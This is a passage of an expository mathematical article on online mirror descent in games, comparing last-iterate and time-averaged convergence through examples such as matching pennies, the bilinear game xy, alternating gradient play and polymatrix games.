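# Last-iterate and time-average convergence of online mirror descent in games, and when averaging helps

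## Games, mirror descent and two ways to read a run

The theory of learning in games studies what happens when people, firms or programs play the same game many times and adjust their strategies slightly after each round, based on what they learned from it. Online mirror descent is a large family of rules for making these adjustments. Its best-known members are projected gradient descent and Hedge, also called multiplicative weights. Over a long run, a player who uses online mirror descent does almost as well against any opponents as the best fixed strategy would have done in hindsight. When both players of a zero-sum game follow such a rule, the time-average of their strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium, but the strategies they actually play may not converge and can circle the equilibrium forever.

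We can read a run of T rounds through its last iterate x_T, the strategy profile played in round T, or through its averaged play x̄_T, the mean of the profiles from round 1 to round T (some authors weight the rounds, usually by step size). Which of the two gets closer to equilibrium, and how fast, depends on the game and on what the players observe.

### Games and their equilibria

Each of N players picks a strategy x_i from a closed convex set X_i. A profile x stacks all the choices, and X is the set of all profiles. Player i incurs a loss ℓ_i(x), which is differentiable, and convex in x_i. Rosen introduced this class in 1965 as "concave games", with players who maximize concave payoffs instead of minimizing convex losses, and proved that an equilibrium exists when the strategy sets are also bounded.

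In a finite game such as rock-paper-scissors, a mixed strategy is a vector of probabilities, the strategy set is a simplex, and the expected loss is linear in the player's own probabilities. *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions* (Mertikopoulos and Zhou, 2016) adds examples from economics and networks. In Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much of a good to produce, and the price falls as output rises. In a congestion game, each player splits a load of traffic over several routes.

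A Nash equilibrium is a profile x* at which no player can lower their own loss by changing strategy alone. Convexity turns this into a condition on gradients. Let the gradient field F(x) stack each player's gradient of their own loss with respect to their own strategy. At an equilibrium, no player's loss falls in any direction in which that player can move. Adding up these first-order conditions over the players gives

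⟨F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every profile x in X.

Conversely, any x* that satisfies the inequality is an equilibrium. For an x that differs from x* only in player i's strategy, the inequality reduces to player i's first-order condition, which is sufficient for a best response because ℓ_i is convex in x_i. Equilibria are therefore the solutions of this inequality, which is called a variational inequality. Without constraints, it reduces to F(x*) = 0.

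### Monotone, co-coercive and strongly monotone games

With a single player, F is the gradient of a convex function, and following it downhill leads toward a minimum. F may not be the gradient of any function when there are several players, and it can rotate. Most of the results below depend on how strongly it rotates compared with how strongly it pulls inward.

A game is monotone if ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ 0 for all profiles x and y. The main examples are two-player zero-sum games with a convex-concave payoff, the smallest of which is usually written xy. The first player picks a number x₁, the second picks x₂, and the first pays the second x₁x₂. Here F(x) = (x₂, −x₁), a vector field that circles the origin, and the monotonicity condition holds with equality for every pair of profiles.

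Co-coercive games satisfy ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ λ‖F(x) − F(y)‖² for some λ > 0. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced this class to the study of learning in games in *Finite-Time Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Agent Learning in Games*. It includes every game with a smooth concave potential or, in terms of losses, a smooth convex one. Chandak, Tamizholi and Bambos (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games*, give a two-player example with losses ½x₁² + x₁x₂ and ½x₂² + x₁x₂. Both players' gradients equal x₁ + x₂, the potential is ½(x₁ + x₂)², and λ is ½. Every point on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 is an equilibrium.

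A strongly monotone game satisfies ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ μ‖x − y‖² for some μ > 0, and has at most one equilibrium. Flipping one sign in the last example gives the losses ½x₁² + x₁x₂ and ½x₂² − x₁x₂. Then F(x) = (x₁ + x₂, x₂ − x₁), the inner product equals ‖x − y‖², and μ = 1. This is the game xy with a quadratic term added to each player's loss, which adds an inward pull to the rotation. Cournot competition with a linear price is also strongly monotone when the firms are alike, with μ equal to the amount by which one more unit of output lowers the price. When the firms differ, the condition can fail. When Mertikopoulos and Zhou drew the firms' price coefficients at random from [0, 1], it held in roughly 65% to 75% of cases.

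If F is Lipschitz with constant L, a strongly monotone game is co-coercive with λ = μ/L². Every co-coercive game is monotone. The game xy is not co-coercive, since F changes from point to point while the inner product stays at zero. Rosen's uniqueness theorem assumes strict monotonicity, which means that the inner product is zero only when x = y. This guarantees a single equilibrium on bounded sets, but Lin and colleagues doubt that any general convergence rate can follow from it, because the inner product can exceed zero by an arbitrarily small margin.

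### The mirror descent update

Mirror descent needs a measure of closeness between strategies. Choose a strongly convex function h, the regularizer, and define the Bregman divergence

D(p, x) = h(p) − h(x) − ⟨∇h(x), p − x⟩,

the height of h at p above its tangent at x. The divergence is zero only when p = x, and in general D(p, x) differs from D(x, p). Scale h so that D(p, x) ≥ ½‖p − x‖². The update is then

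x_{t+1} = the x in X that minimizes η⟨g_t, x⟩ + D(x, x_t),

where g_t is the gradient F(x_t), or an estimate of it, and η is the step size. The first term favours strategies that would have done well in the round just played, and the second keeps the player near their last strategy. Both terms are sums over players, so each player can solve their own part without knowing anything about the others' losses.

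In the textbook *Online Learning*, Orabona (2019) derives this update from gradient descent by replacing the squared Euclidean distance with the divergence defined by h. With h(x) = ½‖x‖², the divergence is ½‖p − x‖², and completing the square shows that the minimizer is the projection of x_t − ηg_t onto X, which is an ordinary projected gradient step. On a simplex, h can instead be the negative entropy, the sum of x_i log x_i. The divergence is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the update is Hedge, which multiplies each action's probability by exp(−η × that action's loss) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

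The gradient step and Hedge behave similarly in the middle of the simplex but differently near its edge. Suppose a player has two actions, the first with loss 1 and the second with loss 0, and η = 0.1. From equal probabilities, the gradient step lowers the first action's probability to 0.45 and Hedge lowers it to 0.475. If that probability starts at 0.01, the gradient step sends it to 0 at once, whereas Hedge lowers it to about 0.009. Hedge never reduces an action's probability to exactly zero, but it is slow to raise a very small one.

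Many results concern a close relative of mirror descent called follow-the-regularized-leader, also known as dual averaging or lazy mirror descent. In each round it chooses the x that minimizes η times the inner product of x with the sum of all past gradients, plus h(x). With entropy and a constant step size, it plays the same strategies as Hedge. With the squared Euclidean norm on a bounded set, it can play different strategies from mirror descent, because it keeps track of how far the gradients have pushed it past the boundary, while mirror descent discards that information when it projects back onto the set.

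### Regret and feedback

A player's regret after T rounds is their total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed strategy in hindsight, holding the other players' moves fixed. A rule is no-regret if regret grows more slowly than T. Mirror descent keeps regret to order √T, and no rule can do better in general against an adversary who picks the losses freely.

The feedback a player gets after each round matters as much as the update rule. With exact gradient feedback, player i sees their own part of F(x_t). In a matrix game, this is the expected loss of every action, including those not taken, against the opponent's current mixed strategy. With noisy gradient feedback, the player sees the same vector plus zero-mean noise of bounded variance. The noise may come from measurement, or from the opponent revealing only the action they drew and not its probabilities. With payoff-only feedback,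 also called bandit feedback, the player sees only the payoff of the action taken and must estimate the gradient from that number.

### One inequality and its two uses

Most rates for mirror descent start from a bound on how a single step changes the divergence to some fixed profile p. Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues (2018), in *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems*, give a short proof. Since x_{t+1} minimizes the update's objective over X, its first-order condition is

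η⟨g_t, x_{t+1} − p⟩ ≤ ⟨∇h(x_{t+1}) − ∇h(x_t), p − x_{t+1}⟩.

Writing out the definition of D shows that the right-hand side equals D(p, x_t) − D(p, x_{t+1}) − D(x_{t+1}, x_t), which is the three-point identity. Hence

D(p, x_{t+1}) ≤ D(p, x_t) − η⟨g_t, x_{t+1} − p⟩ − D(x_{t+1}, x_t).

The player measured g_t at x_t, however, and the inner product contains x_{t+1}. Swapping one for the other adds η⟨g_t, x_t − x_{t+1}⟩, which is at most ½η²‖g_t‖² + ½‖x_t − x_{t+1}‖². The last piece is no larger than D(x_{t+1}, x_t), so the two cancel, leaving

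D(p, x_{t+1}) ≤ D(p, x_t) − η⟨g_t, x_t − p⟩ + ½η²‖g_t‖².

Gradients are measured in the dual norm, which for Hedge is the largest entry in absolute value. The middle term is the progress the step makes toward p, and the last term is the error from taking a step of finite length along a gradient that was correct only at the start of the step.

Now sum over T rounds. The divergences telescope, and if G bounds the size of the gradients,

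Σ⟨g_t, x_t − p⟩ ≤ D(p, x_1)/η + ½ηTG².

For a single player with exact gradients, the left side is at least the regret against p by convexity, so the inequality bounds the regret. *Optimal Hidden-Target Learning for Online Inventory Optimization on General Convex Sets* (2026) still uses it in the same form, for mirror descent as a building block in inventory control. With the best constant η, the bound is G√(2DT), where D is the initial divergence. For Hedge with d actions, losses between 0 and 1 and a uniform start, D is at most log d. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 215, or 0.02 per round.

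The same sum controls averaged play. Let every player use exact gradients, so that g_t = F(x_t). Monotonicity gives ⟨F(p), x_t − p⟩ ≤ ⟨F(x_t), x_t − p⟩, and the left side is linear in x_t, so averaging over rounds yields

⟨F(p), x̄_T − p⟩ ≤ D(p, x_1)/(ηT) + ½ηG².

With η of order 1/√T, the right side is also of order 1/√T. The argument does not require x_t to converge.

The last-iterate analysis sets p = x* and considers each round separately instead of summing over rounds. In a monotone game, the progress term ⟨F(x_t), x_t − x*⟩ is never negative, but it has to outweigh ½η²‖g_t‖² for the divergence to shrink. In the game xy, the progress term is zero everywhere, so the unconstrained gradient step multiplies the squared distance to equilibrium by exactly 1 + η² every round. With η = 0.1, play is about 64% further from equilibrium after 100 rounds than at the start.

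In a strongly monotone game the progress term is at least μ‖x_t − x*‖², and with the Euclidean regularizer

D(x*, x_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − 2ημ) D(x*, x_t) + ½η²G².

This is a contraction down to a floor of about ηG²/(4μ). If gradients are exact and F(x*) = 0, the floor disappears because ‖F(x_t)‖ shrinks near the equilibrium. In the flipped-sign game above, η = ½ halves the squared distance in every round. Noise in the gradients drops out of the progress term in expectation, but it stays in ‖g_t‖² and does not fade as play approaches x*. The floor then remains, and smaller steps lower it but also slow progress.

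Co-coercive games lie in between. Without constraints, the progress term is at least λ‖F(x_t)‖², so for η below 2λ every exact gradient step brings play closer to every equilibrium. Lin and colleagues prove that ‖F(x_T)‖² then falls faster than 1/T. In *Mirror descent learning in continuous games*, Zhou, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2017) require only that the progress term be positive away from equilibrium, a condition they call variational stability. They show that this is enough for the last iterate of mirror descent to converge, even with noisy gradients, but convergence alone does not imply a rate.

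### Measuring the error

Authors measure the distance from equilibrium in at least five ways, and the choice of measure changes the convergence rate. In a one-player example with loss ½x² on the interval [−1, 1], the equilibrium is 0 and the player is at z = 0.01.

| Measure | Definition at a profile z | Value at z = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | ‖z − x*‖ | 0.01 |
| Residual | Size of the violation of the equilibrium condition; ‖F(z)‖ if there are no constraints | 0.01 |
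| Strong gap | Maximum over x of ⟨F(z), z − x⟩ | 0.0101 |
| Duality gap | Total that the players could gain by best responding | 0.00005 |
| Weak gap | Maximum over x of ⟨F(x), z − x⟩ | 0.000025 |

Strictly speaking, the duality gap, also called exploitability, applies to two-player zero-sum games; with one player it is the excess loss. The weak gap, the strong gap and the duality gap are equal in matrix games, so papers on those games rarely need to choose between them. Elsewhere they differ. In the example, the weak gap falls like 1/T while the distance falls only like 1/√T, so two papers could report different rates for the same run and both be right. Some results also bound a squared distance or a squared residual, and the optimization literature often counts the rounds needed to reach an error ε, in which case a rate of 1/√T is written as 1/ε² rounds.

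Ji, Lan and Zhu (2026), in *Computation of Strong Solutions to Stochastic Variational Inequalities*, show how bounds on the residual, the strong gap and the weak gap are related. In a monotone game on a bounded set, a residual of at most ε implies a strong gap of at most ε times the diameter of the set. The weak gap is never larger than the strong gap, but a small weak gap does not guarantee a small strong gap. If the game is μ-strongly monotone, a residual of at most ε also implies that z is within ε/μ of the equilibrium, while a strong gap of at most ε implies only that z is within √(ε/μ).

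With constraints, ‖F(z)‖ does not work as a residual, because the gradient at an equilibrium on the boundary can be large and point out of the set. The residual has to leave out the part of the gradient that the constraints block. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022) call what remains the tangent residual in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*. They needed it because several more common measures, including the gap, can rise from one step to the next even while the method converges.

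Besides the last iterate and averaged play, a run can be judged by its best iterate or by a randomly chosen one. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) defines the best iterate as the round with the smallest duality gap so far, and judges a randomly chosen iterate by the mean duality gap over all rounds. This mean is easy to confuse with the gap of averaged play, which is measured after averaging the strategies. If play circles an equilibrium at a constant gap, the mean gap never improves, yet the gap of the averaged strategies can go to zero.

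Some bounds are anytime, meaning they hold in every round without knowledge of the horizon T. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, insist on this for last-iterate results because otherwise one could run any no-regret rule for T − 1 rounds, play the average in round T, and call that last-iterate convergence.

### Why the last iterate matters

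Someone who only wants to compute an equilibrium of a matrix game loses little by averaging. Mertikopoulos and Zhou point out that in offline computation, the points an algorithm visits along the way don't matter in themselves. In a real game they do, because players' payoffs depend on the strategies they use in each round, and nobody plays the average. Lin and colleagues ask whether traffic settles when network users each follow a no-regret rule to pick a route, or whether everyone keeps switching between the same congested links. In the second case, the average over many days could still look like a sensible division of traffic.

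The other reason is practical and arises when strategies are stored as neural networks. Averaging the weights of two networks does not average the strategies they encode. The losses are also not convex in the weights, and Mertikopoulos and colleagues note that Jensen's inequality, the usual argument for averaging, then no longer applies. One can reproduce averaged play by storing every past network and drawing one at random for each play. The finite-time guarantee in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), which models the alignment of language models as a multi-player game, requires this storage. More often, practitioners keep only the final network. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) lists as a limitation that its convergence proof covers the average iterate, while self-play training in practice produces the last one.

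## Matching pennies under Hedge: the average converges and play does not

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, the first player pays the second one unit, and if they differ, the second pays the first. If the players' strategies x and y show heads with probabilities p and q, the first player expects to pay f(x, y) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The only equilibrium is p = q = ½, and the duality gap at any profile is |2p − 1| + |2q − 1|, which is at most 2.

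### From regret to equilibrium

When both players of a zero-sum game have low regret, their averaged play is close to equilibrium. The proof takes a few lines. Let f be linear in each player's strategy, as it is in every matrix game, and let R₁ and R₂ be the players' regrets after T rounds. The first player's loss in round t is f(x_t, y_t), so

R₁ = Σ f(x_t, y_t) − min_x Σ f(x, y_t) = Σ f(x_t, y_t) − T min_x f(x, ȳ_T).

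The second equality holds because f is linear in y, so that summing f(x, y_t) over the rounds gives T times its value at the average ȳ_T. The second player's loss is −f, and the same step gives

R₂ = T max_y f(x̄_T, y) − Σ f(x_t, y_t).

When we add the two, the payments the players actually made cancel:

max_y f(x̄_T, y) − min_x f(x, ȳ_T) = (R₁ + R₂)/T.

The left side is the duality gap of averaged play. If f is only convex in x and concave in y, the gap is still at most the right side, by Jensen's inequality.

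The idea goes back to *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996), in which one player runs Hedge over n actions with losses between 0 and 1, and the opponent best responds in every round. After T rounds, the Hedge player's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed strategy by at most √(2 ln n / T) + ln n / T, so their averaged strategy guarantees the value of the game up to the same error. Since the error vanishes as T grows, this also proves von Neumann's minmax theorem. The usual reference is the journal version, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). Cai and colleagues state the result as an equality for players who all learn.

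For Hedge with a uniform start, the regret bound G√(2DT) from the previous section implies that the gap of averaged play is at most 2√(2 log d / T) in a matrix game with payoffs between −1 and 1 and d actions per player. In matching pennies the uniform start is the equilibrium and neither player would move, so this example starts both players at 60% heads. The initial divergence D is then log 2.5, or about 0.92, and the gap after 10,000 rounds is at most about 0.027.

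This bound needs a step size chosen for the horizon, here about 0.0135. For any other η, the same calculation gives a bound of 2D/(ηT) + η, which never falls below η however long the players continue. Cheung (2018) points out in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* that with a fixed step this analysis leaves open whether the average converges at all. Players who don't know the horizon can restart with a smaller step each time the number of rounds doubles.

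### In continuous time, play circles

To see what the players do from round to round, follow their log-odds u = log(p/(1 − p)) and v = log(q/(1 − q)). Heads costs the first player 2q − 1 and tails costs 1 − 2q, so a Hedge step subtracts 2η(2q − 1) from u. The second player wants the coins to match, and their step adds 2η(2p − 1) to v. The total divergence from the equilibrium to current play is

E = −½ log(4p(1 − p)) − ½ log(4q(1 − q)).

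Its derivative is p − ½ with respect to u and q − ½ with respect to v. Now let the steps become infinitely small and frequent. E then changes at the rate

−2(p − ½)(2q − 1) + 2(q − ½)(2p − 1) = 0.

The divergence therefore stays constant, and play cycles around a closed curve on which E keeps its starting value. When the second player shows mostly heads, the first drifts toward tails, which makes the second drift toward tails, and so on without end.

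In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) prove that almost every trajectory of continuous-time follow-the-regularized-leader is recurrent, which means it returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The theorem covers every finite two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. The players may use different regularizers, but each must be continuous, strictly convex and smooth inside every face of the simplex.

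Their proof has two parts. First, the flow preserves volume in the space of the players' cumulative payoffs, measured relative to one benchmark action, because the payoff to each of a player's actions doesn't depend on that player's own mix. A ball of starting points therefore can't shrink to a point. Second, the constant divergence keeps each trajectory in a bounded region. By Poincaré's recurrence theorem, almost every trajectory of a volume-preserving flow with bounded orbits returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

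Without an interior equilibrium, the divergence is no longer constant. For strongly convex regularizers, Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that it falls until the players have stopped using actions that are not part of any equilibrium, and that play then keeps moving within the remaining face of the strategy space. If the game's only equilibrium is in pure strategies, that face is a single point and play converges to it.

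The time-average converges faster in continuous time than in discrete time. A player's average regret up to time t is at most (max h − min h)/t whatever the opponent does, so the time-average approaches equilibrium at rate 1/t while play keeps circling.

### Finite steps push play outward

The calculation above shows that each Hedge step, which has finite length, is tangent to a level curve of the divergence E. Since E is strictly convex in u and v, it lies above its tangent planes, so it rises with every step unless play is exactly at the equilibrium. Close to the equilibrium, E grows by a factor of about 1 + η² per round. In the 10,000-round example, the two probabilities end up swinging roughly twice as widely around ½ as they did at the start, even though the averages meet the 0.027 bound.

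In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) prove that in zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, the divergence never decreases and play moves toward the boundary. If there is no interior equilibrium, play approaches the smallest face that contains all the equilibria and moves away from them within that face. The analysis also covers players who use different step sizes, decreasing step sizes, or other regularizers. According to Cheung's summary, play converges to the boundary under rules such as Hedge that keep every probability positive. For other rules, Bailey and Piliouras prove only that play comes arbitrarily close to the boundary infinitely often.

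Cheung's proof covers Hedge with any constant step size up to ¼, payoffs between −1 and 1, and any interior start other than an equilibrium. In each round, the divergence grows by at least a quarter of a weighted sum of variances, where each variance measures how unequal the payoffs of a player's actions are. If the divergence stayed bounded, play would remain in a region away from both the boundary and the equilibria, where this sum has a positive minimum. The divergence would then grow by at least a fixed amount per round and exceed any bound, which is a contradiction. So for every δ > 0, there is a round after which at least one action has probability below δ in each round.

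The action whose probability gets close to zero need not be the same each time. Cheung shows that if the game has a unique interior equilibrium and the steps are small enough, at least two probabilities keep falling below every positive level and then rising back above a fixed one. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) notes that the divergence cannot show how play behaves once it gets near the boundary, because the divergence is infinite at every boundary point.

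### The game xy, step by step

The outward drift is easiest to calculate in the game xy. Each simultaneous gradient step moves the players from (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx), which multiplies their squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + η². If they start at distance 1 and play T = 1,000 rounds with η = 1/√T, or about 0.032, the last iterate is at distance 1.001⁵⁰⁰, or about 1.65.

Each round changes x by −ηy, so the sum of all the y's is the total change in x divided by −η. The same holds for y with the roles reversed. The distance of averaged play from equilibrium is therefore the distance between the start and end of play, divided by ηT. The start and end are at most 1 + 1.65 = 2.65 apart and ηT is about 31.6, so the average lies within 0.084 of equilibrium. The actual distance is smaller, 0.022, because play has just finished its fifth turn around equilibrium and ends in nearly the same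 direction from it as it started.

The same formula shows how much depends on the step size. The table gives distances from equilibrium after 1,000 rounds.

| Step size η | Last iterate | Averaged play | Upper bound for averaged play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 0.032 | 1.65 | 0.022 | 0.084 |
| 0.1 | 145 | 1.44 | 1.46 |

With η = 0.001, play has covered less than a sixth of a turn, so its average is still close to the short arc it has traced. With η = 0.1, play has spiralled out to a distance of 145, and the average is further from equilibrium than the starting point was. A longer run makes this worse, since the distance grows exponentially while ηT grows only linearly. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) likewise concludes that, in bilinear games, averaging works if the iterates stay bounded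 and fails otherwise. Gradient noise would push play further outward.

None of this contradicts the regret theorem, which needs bounded gradients to give a rate. In a game with bounded strategy sets, play cannot diverge to infinity, and a fixed step is less harmful. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019), Bailey and Piliouras proved that gradient descent with a fixed step has sublinear regret in two-by-two zero-sum games, which is enough for the average to converge. They expected the result to extend to larger games, but experiments give some reason to doubt it. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025), Nan, Iyengar and colleagues ran simultaneous gradient steps with η = 0.01 for a million rounds on random matrix games, the smallest 10 by 20, and reported that the averages failed to converge.

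### When the players move in turn

Now let the second player wait for the first player's move and respond to that. In the game xy, the first player moves from x to x′ = x − ηy as before, and the second moves from y to y′ = y + ηx′. This small change stops the spiral, because the quantity

x² + y² − ηxy

stays exactly constant. Before the round it equals x(x − ηy) + y² = xx′ + y². After the round it equals x′² + y′(y′ − ηx′) = x′² + y′y, and substituting y′ = y + ηx′ turns this into x′(x′ + ηy) + y² = x′x + y², the same number.

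For η below 2, the level sets of this quantity are ellipses, so play stays on one ellipse forever. With η = 0.1 and a start at distance 1 from equilibrium, the distance stays between 0.95 and 1.05. The shortcut for the average still works if the average uses the first player's strategies after their moves. It puts the average at most 2.05/(ηT) from equilibrium, which is about 0.021 after 1,000 rounds, compared with 1.44 for simultaneous moves at the same step size. Because the orbit is bounded for a fixed η, the step size does not have to shrink with the horizon, and the average's error falls like 1/T instead of 1/√T.

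Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, prove this for all bilinear zero-sum games without constraints, provided that the geometric mean of the two step sizes is below 2 divided by the largest singular value of the payoff matrix. They explain it using numerical analysis. Simultaneous steps are Euler's method applied to the circular motion of continuous time, which adds energy with each step. Alternating steps are the leapfrog method, which nearly conserves energy. They also preserve volume, so play is recurrent. Unless play starts at the equilibrium, it stays away from it and the last iterate does not converge.

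A player who starts at x₁ and uses alternating gradient steps has regret of at most ‖p − x₁‖²/η against any fixed strategy p, for every T and every opponent. This bound is surprisingly strong, but it does not contradict the √T lower bound for adversarial losses, because the two results count losses differently. When players alternate, the player faces each of the opponent's strategies twice, once before updating and once after, and has already seen the strategy the second time.

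### Alternation with probabilities

Strategies in a matrix game are probabilities, so gradient steps run into the boundary of the simplex. Solvers for large games have long updated the players in turn instead of simultaneously. Poker programs adopted this alternation as a numerical trick, and researchers later proved that it does no harm, but for years nobody could prove that it helps when strategies are constrained.

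Wibisono, Tao and Piliouras obtained the first such result in *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games* (2022), an average regret of order T^(−2/3), compared with T^(−1/2) for simultaneous play. Katona and colleagues later improved the exponent to −4/5. Both results need a regularizer that keeps play off the boundary, as entropy does, so they apply to Hedge but not to projected gradient steps.

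Nan and colleagues reached the full 1/T rate for projected gradient steps in 2025, but only in games with an interior equilibrium, or when play starts very near an equilibrium. They followed the energy

V = ‖x − x*‖² + ‖y − y*‖² − η(y − y*)ᵀA(x − x*),

where A is the payoff matrix and (x*, y*) the equilibrium. This is the conserved quantity from the game xy, moved to a new centre. In rock-paper-scissors, play at first hits the edge of the simplex and loses energy with every collision. Later it settles into an orbit that no longer touches the edge, the energy stays constant, and the gap of the average falls like 1/T. Without an interior equilibrium the energy can also rise, and the proof breaks down. For that case they had numerical evidence: they computed the worst possible gap over all bilinear games of a given scale for horizons from 5 to 50, and it approached a 1/T decline.

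*AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games* (Nan, Kroer and colleagues, September 2026) removed both restrictions. For every matrix game, every starting point and every T, the average of alternating gradient play has a gap of at most 15/(2ηT), provided that η ≤ δ/(2√2 L). Here L is an upper bound on the largest singular value of A, and δ is a constant of the game, defined using an equilibrium in which every unused action is strictly worse than the used ones. Goldman and Tucker proved that every matrix game has such an equilibrium. The constant δ is the smaller of the lowest probability of any used action and 1/L times the smallest disadvantage of any unused action.

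The proof keeps accounts of the energy. In each round,

V_{t+1} − V_t = c_t − W_t.

The collision term c_t is never negative, and it is positive only when a projection cuts some action's probability to zero. The dissipation W_t, also nonnegative, adds the weight on actions outside the equilibrium's support to the force the boundary exerts on actions in its support. A separate inequality bounds ηT times the gap of the average by a constant plus the sum of all the c_t. This gives a 1/T rate if the c_t have a finite total, which always holds without constraints because there are no collisions.

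They do if the step is small enough. Nan and colleagues show that

c_t ≤ B_t − B_{t+1} + ½W_t

for some bounded quantity B_t, so that in total the collisions add at most about half of what dissipation removes. Replacing W_t by c_t + V_t − V_{t+1} and summing over the rounds gives

Σ c_t ≤ 2(B_0 − B_T) + (V_0 − V_T),

and the right side is bounded for every T. They got the idea for the argument from a computer search for energy functions, which found nothing that worked over one or two rounds but found approximate solutions over three or more. They used GPT-5.6 Sol in deriving the proof and checked the result in the proof assistant Lean.

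The drawback of the alternating bound is its constant. At the largest allowed step, the bound is about 21L/(δT), and δ can be tiny. In a game with ten actions per player, L = 1 and δ = 0.001, the alternating bound guarantees a gap of 0.1 only after about 212,000 rounds, compared with about 1,850 for the simultaneous Hedge bound. The alternating bound becomes better only after about 24 million rounds. These are worst-case guarantees, and alternating play did far better than simultaneous play in the 2025 experiments. Players who don't know the equilibrium also don't know δ, but for games with an interior equilibrium, the 2025 paper gives a rule that adapts the step during play and keeps the 1/T rate.

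Alternation helps some learning rules more than others. For fictitious play, where each player best responds to the opponent's past average, Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved a lower bound of order 1/√T even when the players alternate. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) finds a separation between alternating and simultaneous updates for regret matching too, the family of rules behind many poker programs. Before these results, the known 1/T rates for constrained matrix games came from optimistic and extragradient methods, which correct each step with a predicted or extra gradient.

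Alternation cannot make play itself converge, and matching pennies is again an example. Let a = 2p − 1 and b = 2q − 1. Away from the edge, a gradient step of size η in matching pennies is a step of size 2η in the game xy with a and b as the strategies, so alternating play conserves a² + b² − 2ηab. Nan and colleagues start the first player at 75% heads and the second at 50%, which makes this quantity ¼. For η up to ½, the orbit never reaches the edge. The duality gap is |a| + |b|, and its square is at least a² + b² − 2ηab, so the gap is at least ½ in every round. The gap of the average after T rounds is at most 5/(4ηT), which is 0.0025 for η = ½ and T = 1,000.

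## What an average certifies with more than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret puts average play near equilibrium because the players' payoffs cancel when their regrets are added. Firms' profits in a Cournot market don't sum to zero, so they don't cancel, but monotonicity partly makes up for this.

Let x_1, …, x_T be the profiles played in an N-player monotone game on a bounded set X, and define the linearized regret as

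R̂_T = the maximum over p in X of Σ⟨F(x_t), x_t − p⟩.

This is the sum of the players' regrets after we replace each player's loss in each round by its tangent at the strategy they played. Convexity makes it at least as large as the sum of the ordinary regrets, and the two are equal when losses are linear in the player's own strategy, as in matrix games. The √T bound for mirror descent in the first section already applies to the linearized version. As we saw there, monotonicity lets us replace F(x_t) by F(p) before averaging over the rounds, so

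weak gap of x̄_T ≤ R̂_T / T.

Bullins and Lai (2020), in *Higher-order methods for convex-concave min-max optimization and monotone variational inequalities*, prove the same for weighted averages.

The weak gap uses gradients at other profiles p, but a player's incentive to leave x̄_T depends on the gradient at x̄_T. The strong gap uses that gradient, and so, in effect, does the total gap, which extends the duality gap to N players by adding up what each could gain by best responding alone. Cai and Zheng (2023), in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Monotone Games*, note that the total gap is never larger than the strong gap, again by convexity. If F is monotone and continuous, a profile with zero weak gap also has zero strong gap, a classical result of Minty's that *Universal Extra-Gradient Method for Stochastic Variational Inequalities* (2026) restates. A finite run only makes the weak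 gap small, and what that implies about the strong gap depends on the game.

### Polymatrix games and linear gradient fields

In a bilinear zero-sum game, F(x) = Mx + q for a fixed vector q and a skew-symmetric matrix M, so ⟨Mv, v⟩ = 0 for every v. The two expressions being maximized in the weak and strong gaps then agree at every x, because

⟨F(z), z − x⟩ − ⟨F(x), z − x⟩ = ⟨M(z − x), z − x⟩ = 0.

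The weak gap therefore equals the strong gap, and averaged play gets the full guarantee.

Zero-sum polymatrix games extend this to many players. In a polymatrix game, the players sit on a network, each pair of neighbours plays a matrix game, and each player uses the same mixed strategy against all their neighbours. The game is zero-sum if the losses of all players add up to zero at every profile. Here F(x) = Mx, and ⟨Mx, x⟩ is the sum of all losses, which is zero. The midpoint of two profiles x and y is also a profile, so ⟨M(x + y), x + y⟩ = 0 too. Expanding this gives ⟨Mx, y⟩ + ⟨My, x⟩ = 0. Hence ⟨M(x − y), x − y⟩ = 0, as *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (2023) also notes, and the gaps coincide as before.

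Cai and colleagues show that in these games the total gap of averaged play equals the sum of the players' regrets divided by T. Since each loss is linear in the opponents' strategies, player i's regret per round is their average loss minus the lowest loss they could have against x̄_T. The players' average losses sum to zero, as do their losses at x̄_T, so the regrets per round sum to the total gap. If N players, each with d actions, use Hedge from a uniform start and losses lie between −1 and 1, the total gap is at most N√(2 log d / T). For ten players with two actions each, this bound is about 0.12 after 10,000 rounds.

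A linear gradient field is enough even without the zero-sum property. Let F(x) = Mx + q with ⟨Mv, v⟩ ≥ 0 for every v, which is what monotonicity requires. Then

(1/T) Σ⟨F(x_t), x_t − p⟩ = ⟨F(x̄_T), x̄_T − p⟩ + (1/T) Σ⟨M(x_t − x̄_T), x_t − x̄_T⟩,

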